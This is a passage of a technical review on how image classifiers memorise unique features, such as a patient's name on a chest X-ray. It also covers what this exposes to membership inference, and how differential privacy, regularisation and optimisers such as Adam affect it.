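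The way networks learn helps explain the result. A weight in the first layer changes in proportion to the input it multiplies. When $z$ is 0 at ordinary points, those points do not change the weights on $z$, so they cannot train the network to ignore it. The weights keep their random starting values until the marked point alters them. With noise in $z$, nearly every point affects these weights, and training tends to shrink them because relying on a random value causes errors. Yang and colleagues' linear model also predicts that noise in a spurious feature weakens its influence.

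A network trained without the marked point would still have random weights on $z$, so it would respond to $z = 1$ in one direction or the other, and nearly half of such networks might count as having memorised the point. The 82.6 per cent in the noiseless case is far more than half, so the marked point must have had an effect there. But the 41.4 per cent with noise is about what random responses could produce, so the noise may have removed the effect entirely.

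The same problem affects Hartley and colleagues' claim that memorisation begins before a network overfits. Their evidence is a further experiment with 100 networks, in which about 40 per cent were counted as having memorised the value after one pass through the data, and the share grew with more training. Random starting weights could explain a figure near 40 per cent without any learning, and the paper doesn't give the share before training. The later growth is better evidence that the networks were learning the value.

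### Which image and which run

In a second preprint, *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks*, Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022) studied why only some networks memorise the feature. For each of 100 MNIST images and 100 CIFAR-10 images, they put the letter on that image and trained five networks with different seeds. The same marked image could produce a positive score in one run and a negative score in another. Scores varied much more between runs than between repeated measurements of one network.

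A developer therefore cannot clear a dataset by testing one network, since another seed might give a different result. But the sign would probably also change if the letter had a random effect unrelated to memory. In a related experiment with 100 networks per dataset, the researchers compared the letter directly with random patches. In the five highest-scoring networks for each dataset, the letter raised the average probability of the label by 4 to 6 percentage points more than the patches did. These are the most extreme of 100 results, so they overstate the usual effect.

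The choice of image seemed to matter less than Mulchandani and Kim's work would suggest. They found that a line drawn on hard images is much easier to learn than the same line on easy ones. Hartley and Tsaftaris measured each image's self-influence, which is high when training on the image greatly improves the network's prediction for it. Self-influence had a correlation of 0.43 with the image's memorisation score on MNIST, but no clear correlation on Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10.

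One explanation is that the letter itself makes an easy image unusual. When the researchers added it to the MNIST image with the lowest self-influence, that value rose from nearly zero to about 75,000. For the image with the highest self-influence, it rose only from 66,000 to 75,000. The test covered only two images, but it suggests that an image's difficulty before marking may be a poor guide to what a network will learn from it.

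The researchers also looked for the memory inside the network. In the last hidden layer of an MNIST network, one unit responded to the letter but not to random patches. They averaged across 100 networks, each with a different marked image, but all had the same seed and so probably the same starting weights. The unit might therefore have responded to the letter before training. A control network with that seed and no marked image would have shown whether it did.

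In the 2023 paper, Hartley and colleagues make the related claim that networks memorise the whole feature exactly. When they removed pixels from the letter on CIFAR-10 test images, the M score fell, even when they removed only one. The score would fall in the same way for a network that simply added up the brightness in that corner, so the test does not show that the network recognised the letter.

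### The heatmaps

Heatmaps from three CheXpert networks seem to show a much larger effect than 0.7 percentage points. The researchers used Grad-CAM, which finds the features in a late layer that most affect a category's score and maps them back onto the image. When a scan showed the name, the heatmap for consolidation covered the name and little of the lungs. When the researchers removed the name, the heatmap highlighted the patient's anatomy. The same happened on test scans, although in one case removing the name left the heatmap on another feature that looked spurious.

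These results can be compatible with a small M score. Analysts usually scale a Grad-CAM heatmap so that its brightest area stands out, whatever the size of the effect. The published heatmaps also come from a few scans, which may not be typical.

A bright patch over a name in a heatmap does not show that the network has memorized the name. Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps highlighted a tag in dog photographs even for networks that did not rely on it. Such misleading highlights are more likely on CheXpert, because a network trained only on images with a black rectangle in that corner is then given one with bright letters there.

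A network can respond to text on an X-ray without having learned any particular name. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) gave 200 chest X-rays from a COVID-19 collection to a vision transformer pretrained on ordinary photographs. This type of network divides an image into patches and uses components called attention heads to set how much each patch contributes. One of the model's 144 heads concentrated on the top left corner, rather than the lungs, in 62 per cent of the X-rays. On a scan with text in that corner, the head gave a single patch 34.6 per cent of its attention, about 68 times an even share.

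The researchers then replaced the corner with realistic tissue texture. In the scans where the head had focused on the corner, its attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 on average, while in the others it hardly changed. The head behaved similarly on 79 per cent of 200 NIH scans. Nobody had trained this model on a marked X-ray, so memorisation of a patient's name cannot explain its attention to the corner.

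A model can also focus on text without the text affecting its diagnosis. In a version of the model trained to diagnose chest X-rays, switching off the head changed 4.9 per cent of predictions on scans where it had focused on the corner and 5.2 per cent on the others. Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that other heads carry the same information, since the effect of switching off three heads also did not differ between the two sets of scans. Alternatively, the text may have mattered little to the prediction. Their model has a different architecture from the DenseNet that Hartley and colleagues used, but the same caution applies to both. A simple check would be a heatmap of a control network trained without JOHN and tested on scans that show it.

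### Does regularisation help?

Regularisation methods discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. Hartley and Tsaftaris report that these methods do not prevent unique feature memorisation and may make it worse. Yang and colleagues found that two of them, weight decay and random noise added to the inputs, reduced the effect of a rare pattern but did not remove it.

The two preprints tested three other methods. Dropout switches off random connections during training, and batch normalisation rescales the network's internal values using the current batch of images. With data augmentation, the network trains on altered copies of each image, for example with different cropping or contrast. On CIFAR-10, the average score was 0.018 without regularisation, 0.13 with augmentation, 0.38 with dropout and 1.7 with batch normalisation. Most averages also rose on MNIST. The results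 for Fashion-MNIST were mixed, and the second preprint found no significant difference.

Hartley and Tsaftaris suggest that augmentation strengthens the link between the letter and the label because the network trains on many versions of the marked image. But the network trains on only one version in each pass through the data, as it would without augmentation. Another possible reason is that augmentation keeps changing the rest of the image but leaves the letter whole, which makes the letter a more dependable way to fit that image.

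These averages include only networks that scored above zero, so they can hide an improvement. Suppose ten ordinary networks each score 0.02, and with a regulariser nine score below zero and one scores 0.05. The reported average would rise from 0.02 to 0.05, even though the regulariser had worked in nine of the ten cases.

The 2023 paper uses the newer M score and also tests weight decay, but it gives only the highest score in ten runs for each method. For a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, these were 0.190 with dropout, 0.140 with weight decay, 0.039 with augmentation and 0.011 with batch normalisation. The paper reports no matching run without regularisation, but its main results give an average of 0.4 for the same type of network and dataset. If the figures are comparable, every method cut the score by more than half, and augmentation cut it by about 90%.

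They may not be comparable, because it is unclear how the researchers calculated the 0.4. The highest of ten scores is also a poor measure of whether memorisation persists, because it would almost always be positive even if each score were equally likely to be positive or negative. The paper therefore lacks the comparison needed to support its conclusion that regularisation does not significantly reduce memorisation.

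Differences in method may account for much of the disagreement.

| Study | Measure | Marked training images | Which networks the result covers | Unregularised comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartley and Tsaftaris (both preprints) | Change in all the probabilities, compared with random patches | 1 | Only those that scored above zero | Yes |
| Hartley and colleagues | Average change in one label's probability | 1 | The highest of ten runs | No |
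| Yang and colleagues | Share of images whose probability rises by more than 0.1 | 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 100 | The average of all runs | Yes |

Yang and colleagues have the clearest comparison, but they averaged their results across different numbers of marked images, so weight decay might have helped mainly when 20 or 100 images carried the pattern and done little when only one did. No study here properly tests weight decay or input noise on a single marked image.

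The form of regularisation also matters. *For Better or For Worse?* (2024) describes a simple linear classifier trained on images in which one altered input value always revealed the label. The test data lacked this cue. Weight decay gave much lower test error than label smoothing, which makes the training labels less certain, or Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. The cue was faint, so the classifier could use it only by giving it a large weight, which weight decay discourages.

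A bright letter or name needs a smaller weight, so weight decay may do less against it. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved that these models can learn a sufficiently strong feature from a single training example. On the present evidence, regularisation probably weakens some unique features, but developers should not rely on it to remove a patient's name.

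### Keeping names out

Hartley and colleagues recommend software that finds and removes personal information from images before training. They also suggest a filter that rejects or alters new images containing identifying text. The filter would prevent the misdiagnosis in their example even if the network had learned the name, because the network would never receive a scan that showed it.

Removing names from X-rays takes more than deleting a field from each patient's record, because some X-ray machines write text into the image itself. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) cleaned 377,110 chest X-rays for *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports*. Their program converted each image to black and white at three brightness thresholds, searched for text, and put a black box over anything that might identify a patient. It kept useful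 text, such as the direction of the scan.

Two people then independently checked each of 6,900 images and found no identifying information. This is reassuring, but it does not rule out a name remaining on one image. Even if the images were a random sample and the reviewers missed nothing, this result is statistically compatible with about 160 images in the full collection containing identifying information.

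Other datasets have needed more manual work. *A pediatric wrist trauma X-ray dataset (GRAZPEDWRI-DX) for machine learning* reports that text-recognition software was too unreliable to use without checking. The field in the image files that should indicate whether text is part of the picture was also routinely wrong, so the team screened every image by hand and masked 97. People miss text too. *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* notes that dates and times on chest X-rays can be very hard to see, and describes software that detects text for a person to review.

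Anonymisation can introduce new cues. Dutt (2025), in *The Devil is in the Prompts*, studied models that generate chest X-rays from written descriptions and linked traces of anonymisation in the MIMIC-CXR text to memorisation of training images. The study covered image generators rather than classifiers, and these traces are common in the dataset, unlike a name that appears once. Still, developers who replace names with a standard mark should check whether their classifier has learned to use the mark as a cue.

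No independent team appears to have repeated the CheXpert experiment. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* audits medical models for individual patients, but it tests whether a patient's data were in the training set rather than whether a network learned one feature. A replication could train pairs of networks with the same seeds, one with JOHN on a single training scan and one without, and count how many diagnoses change when the name is added to new scans. It should also test other names, such as MARY. If MARY had the same effect as JOHN, the network would have learned to respond to writing in the corner. That would put many more patients at risk of a wrong diagnosis but reveal less about the patient whose name was left on the training scan.

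## What an unusual background reveals about a training image

A network that has linked a detail to a label may also reveal something about the image the detail came from. Leino and Fredrikson (2019) give an example in *Stolen Memories*, from a classifier trained on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs of public figures. One training photograph of Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, had a distinctive pink background. Heatmaps suggested that the classifier recognised Blair by his face in three test photographs, but by the pink background in that training photograph.

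Yang and colleagues make a stronger claim about the same example, that the classifier gave "Tony Blair" a higher probability on all images with pink backgrounds. Leino and Fredrikson's figure does not show this, because the only image with a pink background explained in it is the training photograph.

Pink might raise the probability of Blair's name even on pictures of other people, which is the kind of change the M score measures. An outsider could then infer that the training set contained a photograph of Blair against pink without having seen the photograph. If the background matters only in the original photograph, the outsider needs a copy of that photograph and learns only that it was in the training set. Neither inference is certain, since a classifier trained without the photograph might also associate pink with Blair.

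### Membership inference

Membership inference means trying to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training set. In the usual test, the record comes from the training set or from the general population with equal probability, so guessing is right half the time. The harm depends on the training set. Learning that someone's X-ray was in a training set drawn from a general population may be harmless, but *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* gives the example of a model that predicts how well cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy, where learning that someone was in the training set reveals that they have cancer.

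Classifiers tend to be slightly more confident about images they were trained on. For a typical image the difference is tiny, because the classifier would have learned the same thing from thousands of similar images. An unusual image has few similar ones, so the classifier may label it confidently only if it trained on that image. Feldman and Zhang's definition of memorisation measures this difference.

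Leino and Fredrikson use sunglasses to explain the role of individual features. Suppose celebrities wear them in 10 per cent of their pictures, but they appear in 30 per cent of one celebrity's training pictures, and the classifier has learned this coincidence. A picture of that person in sunglasses is then more likely than usual to come from the training set. If the chance was 50 per cent, Bayes' rule raises it to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10), or 75 per cent. A background found in one of 50 training pictures of someone, but in only one in 1,000 of their other pictures, would raise it from 50 to 95 per cent. These figures assume that the outsider can tell from the classifier how common the feature was in training, which is the difficult part.

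Good test accuracy does not rule out this kind of leak. One of Leino and Fredrikson's networks was only 1.1 percentage points less accurate on new handwritten digits than on its training digits. With access to the network's weights, the researchers could still pick out some images as training images and be right at least 75 per cent of the time.

 

### Rarely marked images

Yang and colleagues tested whether a rare pattern makes the images containing it easier to identify as training images. They divided each dataset into four equal parts, two to train and test the target network and two to train and test a stand-in network. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish the stand-in's training images from its test images, using only the stand-in's outputs and whether its answers were right. They then applied this classifier to the target network, some of whose training images contained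 a pattern, and repeated the experiment ten times.

The classifier was generally more accurate on marked images when only a few carried the pattern. That fits the definition of memorisation. If 100 images share a pattern, the network can learn the link from any 99 of them, so no single image matters much.

The comparison between marked and ordinary images is less convincing. The published design adds the pattern only to training images, so a classifier that labelled every image as a training image would get a misleading score of 100 per cent on the marked ones. In Leino and Fredrikson's CIFAR-10 results, for example, labelling every correctly classified image as a training image identified 99.6 per cent of the training images but was right only 66.6 per cent of the time overall. The trend across different numbers of marked images avoids this problem, although with one marked image, ten repeats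 give only ten results for each setting.

### Images that break a dataset-wide shortcut

When a classifier learns a dataset-wide shortcut, the exposed training images are the ones that contradict the shortcut. In *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025) ran membership tests on Waterbirds and four other datasets. On Waterbirds, they allowed the test to wrongly flag about 3 per cent of images from outside the training set, and counted how many training images it caught. Guessing would also catch about 3 per cent of the training images.

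| Training method | Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds on land caught | Least exposed group caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 34.3% | 30.9% | 3.1% |
| Group DRO | 78.1% | 31.1% | 3.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | 77.7% | 33.2% | 3.1% |

Each network trained on half the data, which left only 28 waterbirds on land, but the results are averages over 32 networks. In CelebA, with the false alarm rate limited to 0.1 per cent, the test identified 4.6 per cent of the blond men and 0.27 per cent of the least exposed group.

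In the text dataset MultiNLI, sentence pairs that contained a negation and were labelled "contradiction", as the shortcut predicts, were the least exposed, at 2.0 per cent. Pairs with a negation and the label "neutral" were the most exposed, at 8.3 per cent. A network can label the first group correctly from the shortcut alone, so training on any one of its pairs changes little.

Group DRO and last-layer retraining more than doubled worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without reducing exposure. Last-layer retraining leaves the earlier layers unchanged, including whatever they retained about individual images. Group DRO gives the rare images more weight, and it raised accuracy on the worst group's training images from 50 to 94 per cent. Zhang and colleagues calibrated their test on ordinarily trained networks, so a test designed for these two methods might detect even more exposure.

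There was no such gap in FMoW, which sorts images into 62 land-use categories. When the researchers merged these into four, exposure fell for most groups but stayed at about 6 per cent for one, creating a gap. Simplifying the task seems to reduce exposure more for ordinary images than for unusual ones.

### Which patients are most exposed

*Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* measured exposure for individual patients in seven datasets: two of chest X-rays and one each of skin photographs, eye scans, mammograms, heart recordings and emergency-department records. For each dataset, the researchers trained 200 networks on random halves of the patients, so each record was used to train about 100 networks and left out of the rest.

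They then calculated an AUC for each record, the chance that a network trained on it is more confident about it than a network that was not:

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{with}} - \mu_{\text{without}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{with}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{without}}^2}}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the networks' confidence, expressed as log-odds, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the mean is 3 for networks trained with the record and 1 for those trained without it, and both standard deviations are 1, the AUC is 0.92. A patient's score is the highest AUC among their records. Taking the highest inflates the scores slightly, but with 100 networks in each group, a patient with ten unexposed records would score only about 0.56 by chance.

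Across each dataset as a whole, the tests did little better than guessing, but they were almost always right for a few patients. Larger networks exposed more patients. On the skin photographs, no image reached an AUC of 0.95 with the smallest network, but about one in ten did with the largest vision transformer reported for that dataset. That transformer was also much better at diagnosis.

The researchers compared the most exposed 1 per cent of records with the full dataset.

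| Records | Share among the most exposed, relative to the full dataset |
|---|---|
| Emergency patients with cancer | 1.2 times |
| Black emergency patients | 1.3 times |
| Emergency patients insured through Medicaid | 2.3 times |
| Mammograms of extremely dense breasts | 8.6 times |
| Mammograms with findings suspicious of cancer | 12.8 times |

The mammogram networks were trained to predict breast density, without tumour labels, but suspicious findings were rare enough in the images to stand out. Small groups were generally more exposed, though exposure correlated only weakly to moderately with group size.

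In Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, Knolle, who led the study, says privacy "that only works on average has little meaning." According to the Technical University of Munich (2026), the researchers want developers to assess the risk to individual patients before releasing a model.

### When the patient returns

Training a network on a patient's records can also affect that patient's own care. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) trained networks on patients' older records and tested them on the same patients' later ones. They again compared about 100 networks trained on a patient's history with 100 that were not, a control that the experiment with the name JOHN lacked. When they divided the networks at random, they found no significant difference for any record.

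Most effects were small, but some predicted probabilities changed by more than 70 percentage points. The effect appeared even in some heart recordings made more than 25 years after the patient's last training record. When patients returned with a new condition, networks that had seen their earlier records were more likely to miss it. The simulation produced a modest number of missed diagnoses, and the researchers had deliberately included many new conditions. Still, the result suggests that lasting features of a patient's body can identify the patient to a network, much as a name in the corner of a scan can.

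### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the outcome of training. In neural networks, the training algorithm usually caps each example's contribution to a weight update and adds random noise. Let $D$ and $D'$ be datasets that differ in one record, $M$ the training procedure and $S$ any set of possible results. The guarantee is

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

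A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. If $\delta$ is zero, seeing the trained network can multiply an outsider's odds that a record was in the training set by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$.

For a group of $k$ records, the guarantee applies once for each record, so the factor becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$. The next table uses the invented set of 1,000 chest X-rays. It shows how sure an outsider who starts at 50 per cent could become that all the marked scans were in the training set rather than none.

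| Feature | Scans with it | Limit at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Limit at $\varepsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patient's name | 1 | 52.5% | 73.1% |
| Pen mark | 3 | 57.4% | 95.3% |
| Hospital marker | 400 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The guarantee therefore restricts what a network can learn from one name but places almost no limit on what it can learn from 400 hospital markers. It has to let the network learn from hundreds of diseased lungs, and because it does not distinguish core features from spurious ones, it also lets the network learn the marker.

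Protection also depends on whether the guarantee covers single scans or whole patients. If it covers single scans, the factor for a patient with ten scans is $e^{10\varepsilon}$. Knolle and colleagues found that protecting single records still left many later predictions affected at $\varepsilon = 1$, while protecting whole patients left at most two affected records at any setting they tested. Duplicate entries and similarities between relatives can still weaken patient-level protection.

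### The cost in accuracy

In Leino and Fredrikson's early experiments, a weak guarantee of $\varepsilon = 16$ reduced accuracy on handwritten digits from 97.3 to 33.1 per cent, and on CIFAR-10 to the level of guessing. They adjusted only the amount of noise and took the other settings from earlier recommendations, so better tuning might have reduced the drop in accuracy.

*Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* cites more recent work in which strong privacy guarantees reduced accuracy only slightly. Knolle and colleagues did find that stronger protection lowered diagnostic performance, but they think they overestimated the loss. To protect whole patients, they kept only one record from each, so part of the loss came from having less data. They also had limited computing power, so they had to use networks with 1.9 million weights instead of 14 million.

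Strict privacy may reduce accuracy most on the images that break a shortcut, since few others can teach the network the same thing. On CelebA, Zhang and colleagues found that strict privacy reduced both the exposure and the accuracy of the worst group. On Waterbirds, where they trained from random weights, changing $\varepsilon$ did not significantly affect exposure.

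## How one marked image differs from a dataset-wide shortcut

Training favours any feature that lowers the average loss, but a hospital marker on thousands of images can lower it far more than a patient's name on a single image.

### The first step of training

Logistic regression shows the difference most simply. It is a classifier with a single layer, which takes a weighted sum of features and turns it into a probability. Let $z_i$ be 1 if training image $i$ has a certain feature and 0 if it does not. Let $y_i$ be 1 for a positive image and 0 for a negative one, and let $p_i$ be the predicted probability that the image is positive. The gradient of the average cross-entropy loss with respect to the feature's weight $w$ is

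$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)\,z_i$$

If all the weights start at zero, every $p_i$ is 0.5, so a positive image with the feature contributes −0.5 to the sum and a negative one contributes +0.5. Suppose half the images are positive, and the feature appears on 95 per cent of the positives and 5 per cent of the negatives. The gradient is then −0.2375 + 0.0125 = −0.225. If the feature appears on only one image in a dataset of 50,000, and that image is positive, the gradient is −0.5/50,000, or −0.00001, which is 22,500 times smaller.

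The weight on the rare feature can still grow, because no other image reduces it. In the rough calculation for Waterbirds, the mismatched images kept the network's confidence in the background cue from exceeding 95 per cent. The weight on a name has no comparable limit, so it keeps growing, very slowly, until the network fits the one marked image.

A name also covers many pixels, and their effects add up. With a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 100 images, the marked image moves the weight on one white pixel by at most 0.0005 in each pass through the data, or 0.05 in 100 passes. After those 100 passes, one such pixel would raise a probability of 50 per cent to 51.2 per cent, and a white square of 25 pixels would raise it to 78 per cent. These figures are upper limits, because the image's error shrinks as the network learns it, but they show how a feature with a tiny gradient can have a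 visible effect, and why the bright noise that Yang and colleagues used was so much easier to learn than their smallest square.

### Does the optimiser matter?

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Plain gradient descent multiplies each gradient by a fixed learning rate. Adam, a common alternative, also divides each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of that weight's past squared gradients. A weight that rarely receives a gradient therefore changes by a relatively large amount when it does.

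Using Adam instead of plain gradient descent could greatly increase how much a network learns from a unique feature. With 50,000 images in batches of 100, one pass has 500 steps. Under plain gradient descent, the weight on the dataset-wide feature at first moves 22,500 times as far per pass as the weight on the unique one. Under Adam's default settings, a weight whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by about one learning rate per step, or 500 per pass. The weight on the unique feature receives a gradient in only one batch, but it moves by about 20 learning rates because nearly all the past gradients in its running average are zero. The ratio is then about 25. This calculation uses only the update rule, and a real network could behave differently.

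In *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) built a linear problem in which this kind of rescaling ruins the classifier. One feature always equals the label, +1 or −1, and two others always equal 1. Each positive example also has one feature that no other example has, and each negative example has five such features. The table gives the weights that fit 60 positive and 40 negative examples exactly, and the scores that new examples receive. The classifier labels an example positive if its score is above zero.

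| | Gradient descent | Adam and similar methods |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the feature that equals the label | 0.966 | 0.25 |
| Weight on each constant feature | 0.013 | 0.25 |
| Weight on a feature unique to a positive example | 0.008 | 0.25 |
| Weight on a feature unique to a negative example | −0.012 | −0.25 |
| Score of a new positive example | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Score of a new negative example | −0.94 | 0.25 |

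Adam gives a feature seen once as much weight as the feature that determines the label. The trained model classifies the negative training examples correctly only because of features unique to each one, so it labels every new example positive.

Experiments on networks give mixed results on whether Adam or plain gradient descent copes better with misleading cues. *Investigating Generalization in Neural Networks under Optimally Evolved Training Perturbations* (2020) reports that small, deliberately misleading changes to training images greatly reduced test accuracy with Adam, while gradient descent was much more resilient. But *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that Adam did better than gradient descent on six benchmarks with spurious correlations, because it learned a richer set of features. *Disentangling Adaptive Gradient Methods from Learning Rates* (2020) reverses the result of Wilson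 and colleagues by constructing a linear problem in which gradient descent learns too slowly and AdaGrad, a relative of Adam, generalises better.

Rescaling does not always help with rare patterns either. In *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, Zhang and Liu (2026) trained small networks on artificial data governed by three rules, one of which applied to only 10 per cent of the examples. On those examples, Adam scored 56.0 per cent and gradient descent with momentum scored 55.6, neither far above guessing. Muon, a newer optimiser that balances each update across directions, scored 67.6. Unlike a name on one image, however, the rare rule was genuine, and it applied to far more examples.

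Hartley and colleagues trained all their networks with Adam, so their results cannot show whether it contributed. Yang and colleagues tried different optimisers, but tuning them did not remove the effect of rare patterns. Adam probably makes a unique feature easier to learn, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Training matched networks with and without the name, under each optimiser, would show whether Adam contributes.

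### How one image changes the answer on another

The gradient calculation covers the start of training. In *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, Bombari and Mondelli (2024) analysed the end of training for a model that takes a weighted sum of fixed features and fits every training example exactly.

1. Train the model without the marked image. It fits all the other training images.
2. Add the marked image. To fit it without disturbing the rest, the model can change only in a direction that the other images do not use. This direction is the part of the marked image's features that no weighted sum of the other images' features can reproduce.
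3. The model moves just far enough in that direction to cancel its error on the marked image.
4. The output for any other image shifts according to how much of that direction its own features contain.

Let $f$ be the model trained on all the images and $f_{-1}$ the model trained without the marked image $x_1$, whose label is $y_1$. For any other image $x$,

$$f(x) - f_{-1}(x) = F(x, x_1)\,\bigl[\,y_1 - f_{-1}(x_1)\,\bigr]$$

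The bracket is the error the model would have made on the marked image if it had never trained on it. $F$ is the feature alignment, which measures how much of the marked image's distinctive part the other image shares:

$$F(x, x_1) = \frac{\varphi(x)^{\top} P^{\perp} \varphi(x_1)}{\lVert P^{\perp}\varphi(x_1)\rVert^2}$$

Here $\varphi(x)$ is the image's list of features, and $P^{\perp}$ removes whatever the other training images can reproduce. An image's alignment with itself is 1.

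Suppose a later patient's scan has an alignment of 0.5 with the scan marked JOHN. If the model's error on the marked scan would have been 0.1 without training on it, training on it shifts the output for the later patient by 0.05. If the error would have been 0.8, the shift is 0.4. The same name on the same later scan can therefore have a small or a large effect, depending on how well the model learned to diagnose the first patient from the other scans.

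The alignment is easy to calculate for a model that uses raw pixels. Suppose the name sits in a corner that is black on every other training scan. Let $S$ be the squared size of the name, and $R$ the squared size of everything else about the marked scan that the other scans cannot reproduce. If a new scan shares only the name with the marked one, its alignment is $S/(S+R)$. The alignment is low when the name is small and the marked scan has many other peculiarities, because the model uses all of them to fit the scan and the name accounts for only part of the fit. This may be one reason why the name changed chest X-ray predictions by less than a percentage point on average, though nobody has measured $S$ and $R$ in those networks.

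Bombari and Mondelli also proved a limit on the average effect. They took a model's outputs on inputs that kept only the spurious part of a training image, and asked how closely those outputs could follow the image's label. The covariance between the two is at most

$$\gamma\,\sqrt{\mathcal{R}}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

where $\gamma$ is the typical alignment and $\mathcal{R}$ is the model's mean squared error on new data. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and balanced labels of +1 and −1, the limit is 0.4 when the mean squared error is 0.64 and 0.1 when it is 0.04. A model that generalises well therefore has less room to memorise spurious features. They proved that the alignment settles near a positive constant for two simplified kinds of network, and found similar behaviour in real networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

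In those experiments, however, every training image had its own random noise around the edge. That resembles a collection of scans that each show a different name, which Hartley and colleagues would call a common concept. The formula for a single image still applies when only one scan has a name, but the average over a whole dataset is of little use for understanding that scan.

### From one marked image to a thousand

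The same algebra covers a mark that several images share. Suppose $m$ images from one category have it, and a model trained only on the unmarked images would make the same error $e$ on each of them. Suppose also that these images share nothing else unusual. Adding the mark to a new image then shifts the output by

$$e \times \frac{mS}{mS+R}$$

In the table, the mark's squared size is a tenth of $R$. The last column shows how much of the shift would disappear if one marked image were missing from the training set.

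| Marked images | Shift, as a share of the error $e$ | Lost by leaving out one marked image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1 points |
| 3 | 23.1% | 6.4 points |
| 10 | 50.0% | 2.6 points |
| 100 | 90.9% | 0.08 points |
| 1,000 | 99.0% | 0.001 points |

The effect of the mark rises steadily with the number of marked images, with no jump between one and two, and its dependence on any particular image falls as steadily. Feldman and Zhang define memorisation by whether leaving out an example changes the model's output. By that definition, the link in the top row is memorisation and the link in the bottom row is not, although the same formula produces both.

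Yang and colleagues found marked training images easier to identify when only a few carried the pattern. Mulchandani and Kim drew a line on randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images and ranked the images by difficulty. When the line was a strong cue, almost all the marked images fell in the easier half, because the network could label each of them from what it had learned on the others. When the line was a weak cue, the marked images were spread evenly across the ranking.

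### Hard images and influential images

Mulchandani and Kim's main result is that a line on 100 hard images misleads a network far more than the same line on 100 easy ones. This also fits the formula, because hard images are those with a large error $e$. The formula makes the shift proportional to the error, but the number of misclassifications would rise faster than that, as it did in their results, because a shift of 0.05 changes few answers and a shift of 0.4 can change most of them.

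The findings of Hartley and Tsaftaris fit less well with the idea that the error on the marked image matters so much. If it does, a letter on an image with high self-influence should leave a much stronger trace. They found a moderate correlation between self-influence and the strength of the trace on one dataset and none on two others, even though they used the 15 images with the highest self-influence and the 15 with the lowest, where a relationship should be easier to see than in the middle of the range.

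The number of marked images may explain much of the disagreement. In the table above, 100 marked images bring the shift close to the full error, so the shift reflects differences in difficulty almost fully. With one marked image, the shift is a small fraction of the error, and that fraction varies with the image's other peculiarities. Random differences between training runs could easily hide the remaining effect of difficulty. With 30 images, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so a weaker relationship could have gone unnoticed.

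The measurements differ too. Hartley and Tsaftaris estimated self-influence by adding up the squared gradients that an image produced during training, which is related to the error in the formula but not the same. They also measured it before adding the letter, and the letter can itself make an easy image influential. Their memorisation score includes any change in the network's probabilities, not only a rise for the marked image's label. Finally, the formula assumes that the model fits the marked image exactly, but they stopped training early, and a network trained that way may never fit the hardest images.

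None of this shows that difficulty matters for a single image. A direct test would add the letter to images, rank them by a network's error, train many networks on each marked image, and compare the probability they assign to its label with the probability control networks assign. The formula is well supported for a mark on 100 images but will remain uncertain for a mark on one until someone runs this test.

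### Why learning from one example can be useful

Feldman (2020) argued on theoretical grounds that a network should not ignore everything it has seen only once, and Feldman and Zhang later tested this argument. As Hartley and Tsaftaris summarise it, image collections have a long tail of rare and unusual kinds, and networks can come close to the best possible accuracy only by memorising examples of them. The memorised examples mainly help with test images that look like them.

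Suppose a collection of 1,000 chest X-rays contains 50 conditions that appear once each, and each condition affects about one patient in 1,000, so that together they affect about 5 per cent of future patients. A network that learned nothing from single examples could fail on all of these patients. One scan doesn't show whether a strange shadow is a disease that will appear again or an accident that won't, but in data like these a network does better on average if it treats the shadow as one that will recur.

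The same assumption leads the model to use a name on one of those 50 scans. The other scans contain neither the shadow nor the name, so the model uses both to fit the label, in proportion to their size. The shadow will help the model classify the next patient who has the condition, but the name will not. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* that training does not separate useful features from useless ones, and that only new data can reveal which are useful.

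In one regression problem, the training labels contain small random errors, and each example has a core feature and some noise of its own. When this noise is faint, the model learns the true relationship and uses the noise only to fit the label errors, which does no harm on new data. When the noise is ten times stronger, the model relies on it to fit the labels and learns the true relationship only partly. Without any noise, the model has to distort the relationship to fit every wrong label, and it fails badly on new data. Memorisation can therefore protect what a network has learned from the core feature, as long as it does not replace that learning.

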